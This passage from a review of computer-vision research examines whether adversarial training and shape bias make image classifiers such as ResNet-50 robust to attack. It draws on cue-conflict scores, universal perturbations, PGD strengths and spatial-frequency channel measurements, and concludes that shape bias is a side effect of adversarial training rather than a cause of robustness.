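| 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.547 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.48 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.46 | 74% |

As the attacks used in training get stronger, the cue-conflict score more than triples, while shape sensitivity ends well below its starting value. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't increase the use of either cue. That holds for texture in all 12 networks and for shape in nine. The three exceptions were all trained against weak attacks, and one of them improved substantially on shape, from 0.563 to 0.665.

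A network can choose the shape label more often without getting better at recognizing shape. Suppose again that, in an image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin adds 3 points to "elephant" and the outline adds 2 to "cat". If training cuts these to 1.5 and 1.9, the answer changes from "elephant" to "cat" and the shape-bias score rises, even though the network now responds less strongly to both cues.

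This probably explains much of the increase, but the single-cue images may also fail to show a real improvement. Their white contours resemble the edge drawings, on which ResNet-50 hardly improved, rather than the silhouettes, on which it did improve. Their textures, such as strawberries and brain coral, may be coarse enough to remain recognizable after a loss of sensitivity that affects fur or skin more. The choice of test clearly matters, because the same 12 networks differed significantly from the ordinary one on Burgert and colleagues' images.

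### Does raising shape bias protect against attack?

If shape bias protected networks, those that acquired it without adversarial training should also resist attacks. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) tested this with universal perturbations in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many different pictures when added to them, so an attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each picture.

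One study tested networks with varying amounts of shape-based training and found that shape-biased models "do not markedly improve adversarial robustness". *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, summarises the result as showing that shape-biased networks are as vulnerable as texture-biased ones. The survey also notes that universal patterns fool networks less often than changes tailored to each picture, so the shape-biased networks failed against a relatively weak kind of attack. Combining shape-biased and texture-biased networks in an ensemble did improve robustness, perhaps because a pattern that exploits one cue is less effective against a network that uses the other.

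*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), however, reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet was more accurate under attack than one trained on ImageNet alone, at several attack strengths. But the attack was PGD with only three steps, compared with 40 in Zhang and Zhu's tests. A network can withstand a short attack just because the attack stops before it finds a change that would fool the network.

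A comparison by Gavrikov and Keuper helps gauge the size of any such benefit. The table pairs ResNet-50s trained on stylized images with adversarially trained ones that have similar accuracy on intact images. The first shape-bias score comes from Geirhos and colleagues and the others from Kim and colleagues.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape-bias score | Accuracy, intact pictures | Accuracy under attack |
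|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 69% | 62.8% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 74.6% | 22.5% |
| Light adversarial training | about 30% | 74.8% | 53.8% |

In both pairs, the stylized network has the higher shape-bias score but is far less accurate under attack. The attack must have been mild, because the stylized networks still classified some pictures correctly, whereas the attack by Chen and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to almost zero. A stronger attack would probably do the same to the stylized networks.

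Zhang and Zhu suggest that robustness is related to the ability to capture long-range features such as shapes, and ask whether other networks that disregard texture might be robust without adversarial training. Their results give this idea little support. On Caltech-256, a network adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255 recognised 22.1% of stylized pictures, and one trained with a limit of 8/255 recognised 19.8%. When attacked at the 8/255 limit, the first network classified 1.7% of pictures correctly and the second 31.2%. The first may well have resisted smaller attacks, but it had the whole gain on stylized pictures and almost no protection against larger attacks.

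### Fine detail as a common cause

Adversarial training could raise both shape bias and robustness, without one causing the other, by making networks less sensitive to fine detail. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A cat's shape consists mostly of low frequencies and its fur mostly of high ones. Gavrikov and colleagues argue that attacks exploit networks' reliance on high frequencies, so training against attacks reduces both that reliance and the influence of texture.

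Zhang and Zhu's results on filtered images fit this account. With high frequencies removed, accuracy was 15.8% for the ordinary network and 71.1% for a PGD-trained one. With only high frequencies kept, it was 16.5% and 3.6%, respectively. Chen and colleagues found a possible mechanism in AlexNet. Adversarial training made its filters much smoother, so the first layer blocked most of the added pixel noise. However, ResNet-50's filters were slightly less smooth on average after adversarial training, so smoother filters can't be the only way to become robust.

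Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks depend on. They used critical band masking, a method from hearing research. If noise in one frequency band ruins recognition, the observer must need information from that band. The procedure was as follows:

1. Convert ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduce their contrast to 20%.
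2. Add random noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, which means that its highest frequency is twice its lowest.
3. For each band, find the strength of noise at which accuracy among 16 categories falls to 50%.
4. Fit a bell curve to the seven thresholds. Its width at half its height is the bandwidth of the observer's "channel".

The bandwidth was 1.00 octave for 14 people, similar to earlier results for recognising letters. Across 76 networks, it ranged from 2.30 octaves for a ViT to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The highest frequency that recognition depended on was therefore twice the lowest for people, about 5 times the lowest for the ViT and about 63 times the lowest for the ResNet.

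Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and channel bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation. Adding the channel's centre and its peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. To test robustness, Subramanian and colleagues attacked each network with up to 32 steps of PGD. Most networks did badly, including most of those without adversarial training, although their shape bias varied widely.

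Among the adversarially trained networks, the relationship with bandwidth was reversed, and those with *wider* channels were more robust. The three channel properties together accounted for 66% of the variation in these networks' accuracy under attack, but with only about ten networks, three unrelated measurements would account for about a third of the variation by chance.

Subramanian and colleagues report that adversarial training widens the channel, making it less like the human one. The network trained with $\epsilon = 1$ had the widest channel, so the widening did not continue up to $\epsilon = 5$. The low contrast of the test pictures may exaggerate the widening. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training severely lowers accuracy when contrast changes, and a network with accuracy already close to 50% without noise will fall below 50% with a little noise in almost any band.

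Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing networks' spatial-frequency channels might make them more robust, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a direct test of this. Training networks to rely on the frequency band that humans use markedly reduced their robustness. A bias towards very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, modestly improved robustness, but combining the two biases left networks less robust than the baseline.

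Reduced sensitivity to fine detail can therefore explain why adversarial training favours shape in the hybrids, but it seems to account for only a small part of the protection against attacks. The rest must come from something else that networks learn from adversarial training but not from stylized training. The evidence suggests that the higher shape-bias score is a side effect of adversarial training, and gives no reason to expect that raising the score by other means will make a network secure.
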